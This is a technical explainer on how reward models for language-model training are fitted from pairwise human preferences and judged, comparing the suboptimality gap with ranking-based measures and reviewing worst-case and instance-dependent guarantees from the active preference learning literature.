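# Judging learned reward models: the suboptimality gap and ranking-based measures

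## How a reward model is learned and used to choose responses

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt (the input to a language model) and a response (one candidate output) and returns a number meant to track how good the response is. Developers fit this function to human judgments and then use it in place of the humans, because people can't read everything a language model produces during training. The finished system depends heavily on that number, so developers need a way to tell a good reward model from a poor one. One common measure is the suboptimality gap, the difference in true quality between the best response and the one the reward model scores highest. Another is how well the reward model orders all the responses. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) criticized the gap because researchers have proved only worst-case guarantees for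 it and because it does not measure how well the reward model orders the responses below the best one. Both criticisms depend on details of how a reward model is learned and used.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known recipe, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good behaviour. It then had the contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

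One reason to collect rankings is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Another, according to Zhao and Jun, is that relative judgments tend to be more reliable than absolute scores. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer directly, in which case developers don't need human comparisons. Liu and colleagues think RLHF remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks, where no such check exists.

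### From true rewards to comparisons, and back

The theory starts from an assumption: each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a single number for its quality, which nobody observes. What people do observe is which of two responses a labeler picked. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

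The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and reward differences of 1, 2, and 3 give 73%, 88%, and 95%.

Suppose a prompt has three responses whose true rewards are 1.00, 0.95 and 0. A labeler picks the first over the third 73% of the time, and the second over the third 72% of the time. The labeler picks the first over the second 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

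Real labels are noisy in about this way. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced the humans with a large reward model, treated its scores as the truth, and sampled labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. Of their 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noise-free labels. But the formula treats all disagreement as chance. As Liu and colleagues note, it implicitly gives every annotator the same preferences, whereas real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

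Fitting a reward model means running the formula backwards. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model, and for each comparison let $y_w$ be the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Maximum likelihood picks the $\hat r$ under which the recorded choices were most probable, or equivalently the one that minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

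In practice, $\hat r$ is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, with a strength proportional to the probability that the current scores assign to the wrong outcome. A comparison that the reward model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore has little effect.

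For a single pair, we can calculate the estimate by hand. Suppose labelers compare the first and third responses 200 times and prefer the first 146 times, a share of 0.73. The likelihood peaks where the score difference equals $\log(0.73/0.27)$, about 0.99, which is close to the true difference of 1. If the first response won all 200 comparisons, the likelihood would keep rising as the difference grew, so it would have no finite peak. This is one reason theoretical papers usually bound the size of the parameters.

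A full ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so OpenAI's contractors produced between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. Comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent, so when OpenAI shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

### The linear case

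Most of the proofs about reward models concern a simpler object than a full neural network. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe each prompt and response by a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, a fixed list of $d$ numbers, and suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features:

$$r^*(x,y) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y).$$

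Only the weights $\theta^*$ are unknown. For a language model, $\phi$ can be thought of as the model without its last layer, which outputs 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues freeze these features only to make the analysis tractable, whereas OpenAI continued to train them along with the weights.

Put the linear reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and the preference probability becomes

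$$\sigma\big(\theta^{*\top}[\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)]\big).$$

The two feature vectors appear only through their difference, so learning the reward is logistic regression with the difference vector as the input and the labeler's choice as the output. Because all prompts share the same weights, a comparison on one prompt also gives information about the others. Zhao and Jun assign a single vector $z$ directly to each pair of responses. This vector changes sign when the responses are swapped, and the sign of $z^\top\theta^*$ indicates which response is better.

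A comparison of two responses gives information about the reward weights only along the difference between the responses' feature vectors. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The difference is $(0,1)$, so the first weight drops out and can't be learned from any number of labels on this pair. This is harmless here because the first weight adds the same amount to both responses, but it would be a problem if another pair differed in the first feature and nobody had compared that pair.

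The prompt with three responses can be written in the same form. Each response gets its own unit vector, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ or $(0,0,1)$, so the three weights are the three rewards. Comparing the first response with the second gives the difference vector $(1,-1,0)$, and comparing the second with the third gives $(0,1,-1)$. These add up to $(1,0,-1)$, the difference between the first and the third. Labels on the first two pairs therefore also determine the reward difference for the third pair, which no labeler has seen. With many responses, determining every reward difference requires a chain of comparisons that links every response to every other.

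### What comparisons cannot reveal

The entries of each of those three difference vectors sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three rewards changes no preference probability. Rewards of 6.00, 5.95 and 5.00 would produce the same labels, on average, as 1.00, 0.95 and 0. This also holds outside the linear case. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt, and note that equivalent functions give identical preferences under the Bradley-Terry model. The added constant can be different for every prompt, and no number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can determine it.

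People who need a definite number adopt a convention. OpenAI shifted its reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average, and Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero, but neither convention adds information about quality.

A raw score therefore has no meaning by itself. If one response scores 3 and a response to another prompt scores 2, the scores don't show which is better. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that one should evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to downstream, and should not read its scores as absolute utilities. Any sensible measure must stay the same under a shift of this kind. The suboptimality gap meets this requirement because it is a difference between two true rewards for one prompt, and so does any measure that depends only on the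 order of the responses.

Under the formula above, the data determine the scale of the scores, because doubling every reward changes the probabilities (a 73% preference becomes 88%). But this holds only because the formula assumes a particular amount of labeler noise. Aouad and colleagues write the model with an explicit noise parameter that divides the reward difference. If that parameter is unknown, large rewards judged by careless labelers can produce the same preference probabilities as small rewards judged by careful ones. The data then determine the order of the responses but not the size of the differences between their rewards.

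### Three ways to use the scores

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Three policies built from a reward model appear often in the literature, and each uses the model's scores differently.

The greedy policy returns the response with the highest score:

$$\hat\pi(x) = \arg\max_y \hat r(x,y).$$

Zhu and colleagues judge a learned reward model by how well its greedy policy performs. This policy picks the response with the highest learned score. It is easy to analyse, and easy to run on a short list of candidates, but there are far too many possible texts to score them all. The policy's output depends only on which response scores highest, so rearranging the lower scores among the other responses would not change it.

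Best-of-n is a practical version of the greedy policy. It samples $n$ responses from an existing language model, the reference model, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls it perhaps the most widely used method for steering a model's output without retraining. Suppose the reference model produces each of the three responses with probability one third, and the scores are in the right order. With $n=2$, best-of-n returns the best response with probability 5/9, the second with probability 3/9 and the worst with probability 1/9, since it returns the worst only when both draws are the worst. With $n=10$, it returns the best response 98% of the time. When the best response is missing from the sample, the result depends on how the others are ranked, so best-of-n depends on the whole order of the scores but not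 on how far apart they are.

Best-of-n can return only responses that the reference model can produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) bounds how far the best-of-n policy can move from the reference model in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compute it, we take the logarithm of a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and average this over responses drawn from the new policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for $n=16$ and only about 8 for $n=8{,}192$, so it grows slowly as more responses are sampled.

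The KL-regularised policy uses the same divergence as a penalty during training. Its objective is the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

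Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because $Z(x)$ cancels it, but the gaps between scores now matter. Suppose the reference model again gives the three responses equal probability and the scores equal the true rewards. With $\beta=1$ the policy returns them 43%, 41% and 16% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ the figures are 62%, 38% and practically zero, and with $\beta=0.01$ the policy returns the first response over 99% of the time. As $\beta$ decreases, the policy thus moves from close to the reference model to close to the greedy policy.

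Computing $Z(x)$ for a real language model means summing over every possible response, which Rafailov and colleagues note takes too much computation to be practical. Developers instead use reinforcement learning to approach the optimal policy that the formula describes. (Rafailov and colleagues' own method rearranges the formula to train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.) On a fixed pool of responses, however, the policy can be computed exactly. Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 sampled responses for each of 128 prompts, and applied best-of-n to the same pools.

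### Two reward models for one prompt

Three responses to the same prompt as before are enough to show why the choice of measure matters. In this example, two teams have each trained a reward model on that prompt.

| Response | True reward | Score from Model A | Score from Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Both models use the same three scores, and each misorders one of the three pairs. Model A ranks the best response first but swaps the lower two, so a response with a true reward of zero ranks second. Model B swaps the upper two, which labelers can barely tell apart, and correctly ranks the third response last.

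The Bradley-Terry model does not show which error is worse. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats the reward learned from a dataset and the quality of a reward model as separate questions. On the second, it states only the ideal that high reward should go with good downstream performance. Model A and Model B each fall short of that ideal somewhere, so the ideal does not determine which is the better reward model.

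## The suboptimality gap and the guarantees proved for it

Consider a policy $\pi$ that returns one response to each prompt. Its suboptimality gap on a prompt $x$ is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response it returns:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi,x)=\max_y r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,\pi(x)).$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero when the policy returns a best response. Of the two reward models compared above, Model A's greedy policy returns the first response and has a gap of zero, while Model B's returns the second response and has a gap of 0.05. Model A is slightly better by this measure, and its high score for the worst response does not affect its gap.

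### From one prompt to many

A language model answers many prompts, so researchers need a way to combine the gaps into one number. Zhu and colleagues take the mean over a distribution of prompts $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{AvgGap}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{gap}(\pi,x)\big].$$

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, take the largest gap instead:

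$$\mathrm{WorstGap}(\pi)=\max_{x}\,\mathrm{gap}(\pi,x).$$

So do Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, and Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*. Mehta and colleagues point out that the worst-case form is stronger. If no prompt has a gap above 0.1, the average gap is at most 0.1 under every distribution of prompts, but the average can also be 0.1 when one prompt in a thousand has a gap of 100.

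A related measure in the bandit literature is simple regret, the loss from the final choice once learning is over. Cumulative regret adds up the losses during learning. It matters when a doctor tests treatments on patients, because those who receive poor treatments suffer. A labeler who reads a poor response loses only a little time, so researchers studying how to collect comparisons mostly care about the final policy.

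In an appendix, Das and colleagues also define a simple regret for preferences that don't come from a reward. It is the probability that a labeler prefers the best response to the returned one, minus one half. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of $g$ corresponds to a simple regret of $\sigma(g)-1/2$, so Model B's gap of 0.05 becomes about 0.012.

The papers also seem to disagree about which response to use as the benchmark. The Condorcet winner is the response that labelers prefer to each of the others more often than not. The Borda winner is the response with the best chance of beating another response chosen at random. Das and colleagues write that they use the Condorcet winner and that Mehta and colleagues use a weaker benchmark, the Borda winner.

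The two winners can differ. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C every time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B beats a random rival about 75% of the time and A only 51%. But no set of true rewards produces these preferences under the Bradley-Terry model, because raising a response's true reward raises its chance of beating each rival. Both winners are then the response with the highest true reward.

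Mehta and colleagues define their gap on the true reward, and use the chance of beating a random rival only as a quantity they can estimate from labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the benchmark is therefore the same in all these papers. The difference is that Mehta and colleagues must assume this chance of winning is about as simple a function of the features as the reward itself. Das and colleagues object that this assumption generally fails, because applying the logistic function to a linear reward gives a nonlinear function.

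### Why theorists use the gap

The gap is in units of reward, which the Bradley-Terry model translates into preference probabilities. If the gap on a prompt is 0.1, a labeler would prefer the best response to the returned one 52.5% of the time, which is a hardly noticeable difference. If the gap is 5, the labeler would prefer the best response over 99% of the time.

The gap also concerns the response that the user receives. In the ECML PKDD 2025 version of their paper, Das and colleagues note that a good reward function is sufficient for a good policy but not necessary. A reward model can make large errors about responses that the policy never returns without making any user worse off. The worst-case form of the gap also needs no assumption about which prompts people will send, and developers often can't know this in advance.

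For a theorist, the main attraction is probably that a bound on the gap follows almost immediately from a bound on estimation error. Suppose that for every prompt and every pair of responses, the reward model estimates the difference in true reward to within $b$:

$$\Big|\big[r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big]-\big[\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big]\Big|\le b.$$

Then the greedy policy loses at most $b$ on any prompt. To see why, fix a prompt $x$, and let $y^*$ be the best response and $\hat y$ the greedy policy's response.

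1. By assumption, the true difference between $y^*$ and $\hat y$ is at most the estimated difference plus $b$.
2. The greedy policy picked $\hat y$ because no response scores higher, so $\hat r(x,y^*)-\hat r(x,\hat y)\le 0$.
3. Combining the two gives

$$r^*(x,y^*)-r^*(x,\hat y)\;\le\;\hat r(x,y^*)-\hat r(x,\hat y)+b\;\le\;b.$$

The prompt was arbitrary, so the worst-case gap is also at most $b$. Verma and colleagues prove this as a lemma. If instead each individual reward is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the same argument works with $b=2\varepsilon$.

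The bound can be very loose. Model B's largest error in a difference is 0.1, and its gap is 0.05. Model A scores the third response 0.95 above the second when it is really 0.95 below, an error of 1.9, but its gap is zero. So the bound guarantees a small gap when $b$ is small, but the gap can also be small when $b$ is large.

### A prompt that random sampling misses

The bound $b$ must hold on every prompt, including unlabeled ones. Das and colleagues constructed an example in which sampling prompts at random leads to a large worst-case gap.

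There are $N$ prompts, each with two responses, and the reward is linear with two unknown weights. On $N-1$ ordinary prompts, the difference between the feature vectors of the better and the worse response is $(1,0)$. On one odd prompt it is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are

$$\theta^*=\alpha\,\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad \alpha=2\ln(N-1).$$

This vector lies halfway between the two difference vectors, at 60 degrees from each. The better response's reward is therefore higher by $\alpha/2=\ln(N-1)$ on every prompt, and a labeler picks it with probability $1-1/N$.

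The developer draws $T$ prompts uniformly at random and has a labeler compare the two responses to each. The developer then fits the weights by maximum likelihood, constraining their length to at most $\alpha$, and uses the greedy policy.

With $N=1001$ and $T=50$, the better response leads by $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, on every prompt. The probability that all 50 draws are ordinary prompts is $(1000/1001)^{50}$, and the probability that the labeler then picks the better response all 50 times is the same. The probability of both is therefore $(1000/1001)^{100}$, or about 0.905.

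When both things happen, every comparison has the difference vector $(1,0)$. The likelihood then depends only on the first weight and rises as that weight grows, so the best fit within the allowed length is $\hat\theta=(\alpha,0)$. With these weights, the better response scores 13.8 higher on the 1,000 ordinary prompts. On the odd prompt the worse response scores 6.9 higher, so the greedy policy returns the worse response.

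The worst-case gap is therefore about 6.9. The average gap over uniformly drawn prompts is 6.9 divided by 1,001, or about 0.007.

A developer can tell from the worst-case gap of 6.9 that there is some prompt on which nearly every labeler would reject the returned response, but not how common that prompt is. The average gap of 0.007 means that almost nothing is lost on typical traffic, as long as real traffic looks like the distribution used to compute the average. If that prompt made up a tenth of real traffic, the average gap would be 0.69. The average is probably the better guide for a chatbot that suggests film titles. If the prompt is a question about a drug overdose, I expect most developers would want the worst case as well.

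The example depends on a small budget, because with 5,000 random draws the chance of never seeing the odd prompt falls below 1%. Das and colleagues therefore assume far fewer comparisons than prompts. The example also depends on the features, since comparisons on the ordinary prompts give no information about the second weight. The theorem shows that random sampling can fail this badly, but not how often real collections of prompts look like this one.

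### Choosing comparisons by their uncertainty

Das and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Active Preference Optimization (APO), which chooses each comparison in light of the ones before it. For a pair of responses to some prompt, let $z$ be the difference between their feature vectors. After some comparisons with difference vectors $z_s$, APO measures how uncertain it still is about the pair by

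$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_s \sigma'(z_s^\top\hat\theta)\,z_s z_s^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ measures how much information there is in each direction from the comparisons, with a small $\lambda$ to keep it invertible. The slope $\sigma'$ of the logistic function is 1/4 when two responses are tied and close to zero when one is almost sure to win, so a lopsided comparison adds little information. In each round, APO fits the weights, finds the prompt and pair of responses with the largest $u$, and requests a label for that pair. After the last round, it averages the fitted weights from all rounds and returns the greedy policy for the average.

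APO can learn the true weights from comparisons on just two of the 1,001 prompts. Once it has a label on an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt has the larger uncertainty, so APO selects it next. If both labels come out as expected, the maximum likelihood estimate equals the true weights.

The guarantee is that with high probability

$$\mathrm{WorstGap}\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(d\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}}\right),$$

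where $d$ is the number of weights and $\tilde O$ hides constants, logarithms and some factors that depend on the allowed size of the weights. To halve the bound, a developer needs about four times as many comparisons.

The proof extends the argument from estimation error. The gap on any prompt is at most the average, over rounds, of the error in one estimated reward difference. That error is at most the pair's uncertainty $u$ multiplied by the overall error in the weights, measured in the units that $H$ defines. In each round, APO selects the most uncertain pair across all prompts, so the uncertainty of that pair bounds the uncertainty of every other pair. Each comparison shrinks the uncertainty in its own direction, so the sum of the selected pairs' uncertainties over $T$ rounds grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, and their average shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

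The factor $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over the reward differences that the assumptions allow. For differences up to $m$, it equals $e^m+2+e^{-m}$, which is about 5 for $m=1$, 150 for $m=5$ and 22,000 for $m=10$. It is large when some comparisons are so one-sided that their labels carry almost no information about the size of the reward difference.

This makes the bound useless on Das and colleagues' example, where two well-chosen comparisons would have been enough. The weights there can have length 13.8, which puts $\kappa$ at about a million. Even without the hidden factors, $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ stays above 6.9, the largest possible gap, until $T$ reaches about 84,000.

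Mehta and colleagues earlier proved a bound of order $d\log T/\sqrt T$ for linear rewards. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, picks the prompt where its optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best achievable value are furthest apart, then compares the most promising response on that prompt with a random one. Das and colleagues consider the random choice wasteful, because a labeler will nearly always reject a random response and the label will provide very little information. Mehta and colleagues make a similar point about language models, where a random string of tokens is obviously not natural language, and they use a different method there. According to Das and colleagues, the earlier bound also grows in proportion to $\kappa$, while theirs grows only in proportion to $\sqrt\kappa$.

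### How much better could an algorithm do?

Das and colleagues added a lower bound in the 2025 version. For any algorithm, however it picks its prompts and responses, there are true weights for which the expected worst-case gap after $T$ comparisons is at least a constant times $d/\sqrt T$.

The proof needs only one prompt. Each response is a list of $d$ numbers, each either $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, and each true weight is either $1/\sqrt T$ or $-1/\sqrt T$. The best response matches the sign of every weight, and each mismatch lowers the reward by $1/\sqrt T$. The weights are so small that the algorithm can't reliably learn their signs from $T$ comparisons. Averaged over all possible weights and all $d$ positions, the probability that it gets a sign wrong is at least $e^{-1/2}/4$, about 15%. For some choice of weights, the expected gap is therefore at least $0.15\,d/\sqrt T$. The rewards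 of the best and worst responses differ by $d/\sqrt T$, so this is at least 15% of the largest possible gap.

APO's guarantee matches this lower bound in its dependence on $d$ and $T$, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee also has a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ that the lower bound lacks, and Das and colleagues conjecture that a better lower bound would contain it too.

The weights in the hard problem shrink as $T$ grows, so the hard problem is different for each label budget. A developer has one problem, whose rewards don't change as labels are added, and the theorem doesn't rule out faster progress there. In this literature, "worst-case" can refer to the worst prompt within a problem, which the gap measures, or to the worst problem within a class, which the guarantee covers. Zhao and Jun object to both together, but one could still measure the gap at the worst prompt and prove a bound that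 improves when the problem is easy.

Verma and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is linear. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, estimates the reward with a neural network and chooses prompts much as APO does. For the chosen prompt it takes the response that the network scores highest, and compares it with a second response that has a high score or a very uncertain one. They state a bound on the worst-case gap of

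$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\tilde d/T}\right),$$

where the effective dimension $\tilde d$ roughly measures how many directions the features vary in. They present this as an improvement on the earlier bounds by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d}$.

There are reasons to doubt the proof. It requires the comparisons to cover every direction in feature space, with coverage that grows in proportion to $T$. To show this, it uses an upper bound on the average coverage where it needs a lower bound. The result also assumes a network whose width grows with $T$, so the network has more parameters than there are comparisons. The algorithm measures coverage in a space with one dimension per parameter, and $T$ comparisons can cover at most $T$ of those dimensions, so some directions remain uncovered. The proof therefore doesn't establish a $1/\sqrt T$ rate for non-linear rewards, though that rate may well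 hold.

### When the greedy policy fails on fixed data

Developers often have to work with comparisons that someone else collected. For this case, Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted weights approach the true ones at a rate of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ comparisons, when the error in each direction is weighted by how well the data cover it. Even so, the greedy policy may not approach the best policy. They give a linear problem with four responses, and a way of sampling the comparisons, for which the greedy policy's expected gap is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

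The prompt with three responses shows how something like this can happen. Suppose labelers compare the first and second responses thousands of times, but compare the third with the first only once. The third is worse than the first by 1.00, yet it wins that single comparison 27% of the time. If it does, nothing else in the data contradicts the result, and maximum likelihood raises its score as far as the limit on the weights allows. The greedy policy then returns the worst response, and the gap is 1.00. The expected gap is therefore at least 0.27, no matter how many more times labelers compare the first two. The reward model is very accurate on the pair that makes up nearly all of the data, but the greedy policy picks the response with the highest score, even when that score depends on a single comparison.

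Zhu and colleagues fix this with a pessimistic policy. They consider all the weights that remain plausible given the data and choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those weights. In effect, this lowers each response's score according to its uncertainty. The third response's score is high but extremely uncertain, so the pessimistic policy would avoid it. On the problem with four responses, the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability.

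In general, the bound for the pessimistic policy is the estimation error multiplied by a term for how well the data cover the best responses. Poor coverage of bad responses does little harm, because the penalty keeps the policy away from them. But if the data barely cover the best responses, the bound is weak and the policy may miss them. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given level of coverage.

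They suggest that this explains why developers penalise a policy for moving away from the reference model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those that labelers have seen. If this explanation is right, the greedy policy is a harsher test of a reward model than the policy most developers train.

### What the language-model experiments measured

Das and colleagues prove bounds on the worst-case gap, but in their experiments with language models they report ranking accuracy and win rates, because computing the gap on even one prompt would require the true reward of the best possible response. Nobody can search all possible texts to find that response.

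In Das and colleagues' first task, GPT-2 had to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier stood in for the true reward. With labels on 5% of the training pairs, APO produced a reward model that ranked more accurately than the one random sampling produced with 40%. They then trained one policy on an APO reward model that used labels on 10% of the pairs, and another on the most accurate reward model from random sampling, which used labels on 40%. In the 2024 version, they report that the APO policy beat the other 60 to 40.

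The 2025 version instead compares each policy with the fine-tuned model from which training started. Das and colleagues report win rates of 72% for APO, 62% for Mehta and colleagues' method for language models, 56% for another active method called APL, and 54% for random sampling.

The second task was dialogue, with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2b and another reward model as the judge. APO again gave higher ranking accuracy than random sampling for the same number of labels, and again beat it 60 to 40 in the 2024 version. In the 2025 version, the win rate against the starting model was 55% for APO and 40% for random sampling. Das and colleagues built this training set with many close pairs and few easy ones. They expected random sampling to do badly on such data, so APO's advantage may be smaller on ordinary data.

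These results are good evidence that choosing comparisons carefully saves labels, but much weaker evidence about the theorem. The version of APO in the experiments picks batches from a fixed pool of pairs and uses a simpler uncertainty matrix that ignores the slope $\sigma'$. It also trains the final policy using reinforcement learning with a penalty, while the proof covers the greedy policy. The reported figures are also averages over test prompts. In the example with 1,001 prompts, the reward model orders 99.9% of the pairs correctly and still has a worst-case gap of 6.9, and a test set of a few hundred random prompts would probably miss the prompt where that gap occurs.

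## Why worst-case guarantees do not tell easy problems from hard ones

Zhao and Jun's first complaint about the suboptimality gap combines an objection to the worst prompt with an objection to the worst problem. Both appear as maxima when we write out what a typical guarantee bounds:

$$\sup_{r^*\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_x\,\mathrm{gap}(\hat\pi,x)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is a class of possible true rewards, and the expectation is over the labels. The measure already includes the maximum over prompts, and the bound adds the supremum over true rewards.

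Zhu and colleagues change only the measure. They average the gap over prompts, but their rates still cover the hardest problem. Zhao and Jun's evidence is mostly about the bounds. Earlier rates are typically of order $d/\sqrt T$, whether the problem is easy or hard. Zhao and Jun find the same weakness in work that measures the error in estimated reward differences instead of the gap, so using the gap can't be the only cause.

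### One pair and a majority vote

Suppose a developer has one prompt with two responses whose true rewards differ by a margin $\Delta>0$. The developer collects $T$ independent labels on this pair and returns the response with more votes. The suboptimality gap is $\Delta$ if the majority is wrong and zero otherwise, so the expected gap is $\Delta$ times the probability of a wrong majority.

Each labeler picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. For the majority to be wrong, the better response's share of the votes must be at least $\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12$ below what we expect. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent votes strays from its mean, then gives

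$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{gap}]\;\le\;\Delta\,\exp\!\Big(-2T\big(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big)\;\approx\;\Delta\,e^{-T\Delta^2/8}.$$

The approximation holds for small margins, where $\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12$ is about $\Delta/4$.

The margin appears twice in this bound because a larger margin makes a mistake worse but also less likely. The approximate bound is largest where its derivative is zero, at $\Delta=2/\sqrt T$, and its value there is $2e^{-1/2}/\sqrt T$, or about $1.21/\sqrt T$. The table gives the bound for three fixed margins and for the margin that maximizes it at each number of labels.

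| Margin | 100 labels | 400 labels | 1,600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.027 | 0.00007 |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Hardest | 0.12 | 0.061 | 0.030 |

With 100 labels, the hardest margin is 0.2. At a margin of 0.1 the majority is wrong more often, but each mistake costs half as much. (These are upper bounds. The actual expected losses at margins of 0.2 and 0.1 are both about 0.03.)

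A worst-case guarantee contains only the last row. The values in that row halve each time the number of labels quadruples, because the hardest margin shrinks as the number of labels grows, like the weights in Das and colleagues' lower bound. If a developer's margin is fixed at 0.2, going from 100 labels to 1,600 reduces the bound for that margin by a factor of about 1,700, while the worst-case figure falls by a factor of four.

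The developer uses the same majority vote in every row, so a procedure with a slow worst-case rate can still learn quickly on an easy problem. The worst-case rate is slow because the proof also covers hard problems. A developer who knows only that rate can't work out how much better the procedure will do on their own problem.

### From a worst-case bound to one that depends on the margin

With many prompts, a worst-case bound can be turned into one that depends on the problem. Assume that on every prompt, each response that isn't among the best falls short of the best by at least $\Delta_{\min}$. The gap on any prompt is then either zero or at least $\Delta_{\min}$. If a theorem guarantees that the worst-case gap is below $\Delta_{\min}$, the gap is zero on every prompt.

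Das and colleagues' bound for APO is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$. Ignoring hidden factors, the bound is below $\Delta_{\min}$ when $T$ exceeds about $\kappa d^2/\Delta_{\min}^2$, and APO's policy then returns a best response to every prompt with high probability. An instance-dependent guarantee is therefore possible for the suboptimality gap, and this one follows from a bound that Zhao and Jun classify as worst-case.

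The argument depends on taking the maximum gap over prompts. A policy with an average gap below $\Delta_{\min}$ could still fail on a rare prompt, as random sampling does in Das and colleagues' example with one odd prompt. Wang, Cui and Du (2022) likewise warn in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that when a policy acts over several steps, a small average loss does not prove that it acts optimally in situations it rarely meets.

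*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) builds a similar idea into an algorithm. In each round, a prompt arrives at random, and the algorithm pairs a promising response with a random one. It requests a label only if its uncertainty about the pair is above a threshold proportional to $\Delta_{\min}/\sqrt d$. Below the threshold, the error in the estimated reward difference is smaller than $\Delta_{\min}$, so the chosen response must be optimal and the algorithm doesn't need the label.

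Ji and colleagues show that, with high probability, the total loss over all rounds is at most of order $d^2/\Delta_{\min}$ and the number of labels is at most of order $d^2/\Delta_{\min}^2$. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. This instance-dependent guarantee for learning from comparisons predates Zhao and Jun's paper, which doesn't cite it. It doesn't strictly contradict their claim about earlier work, because it bounds the sum of losses on prompts as they arrive, not the maximum loss over all prompts.

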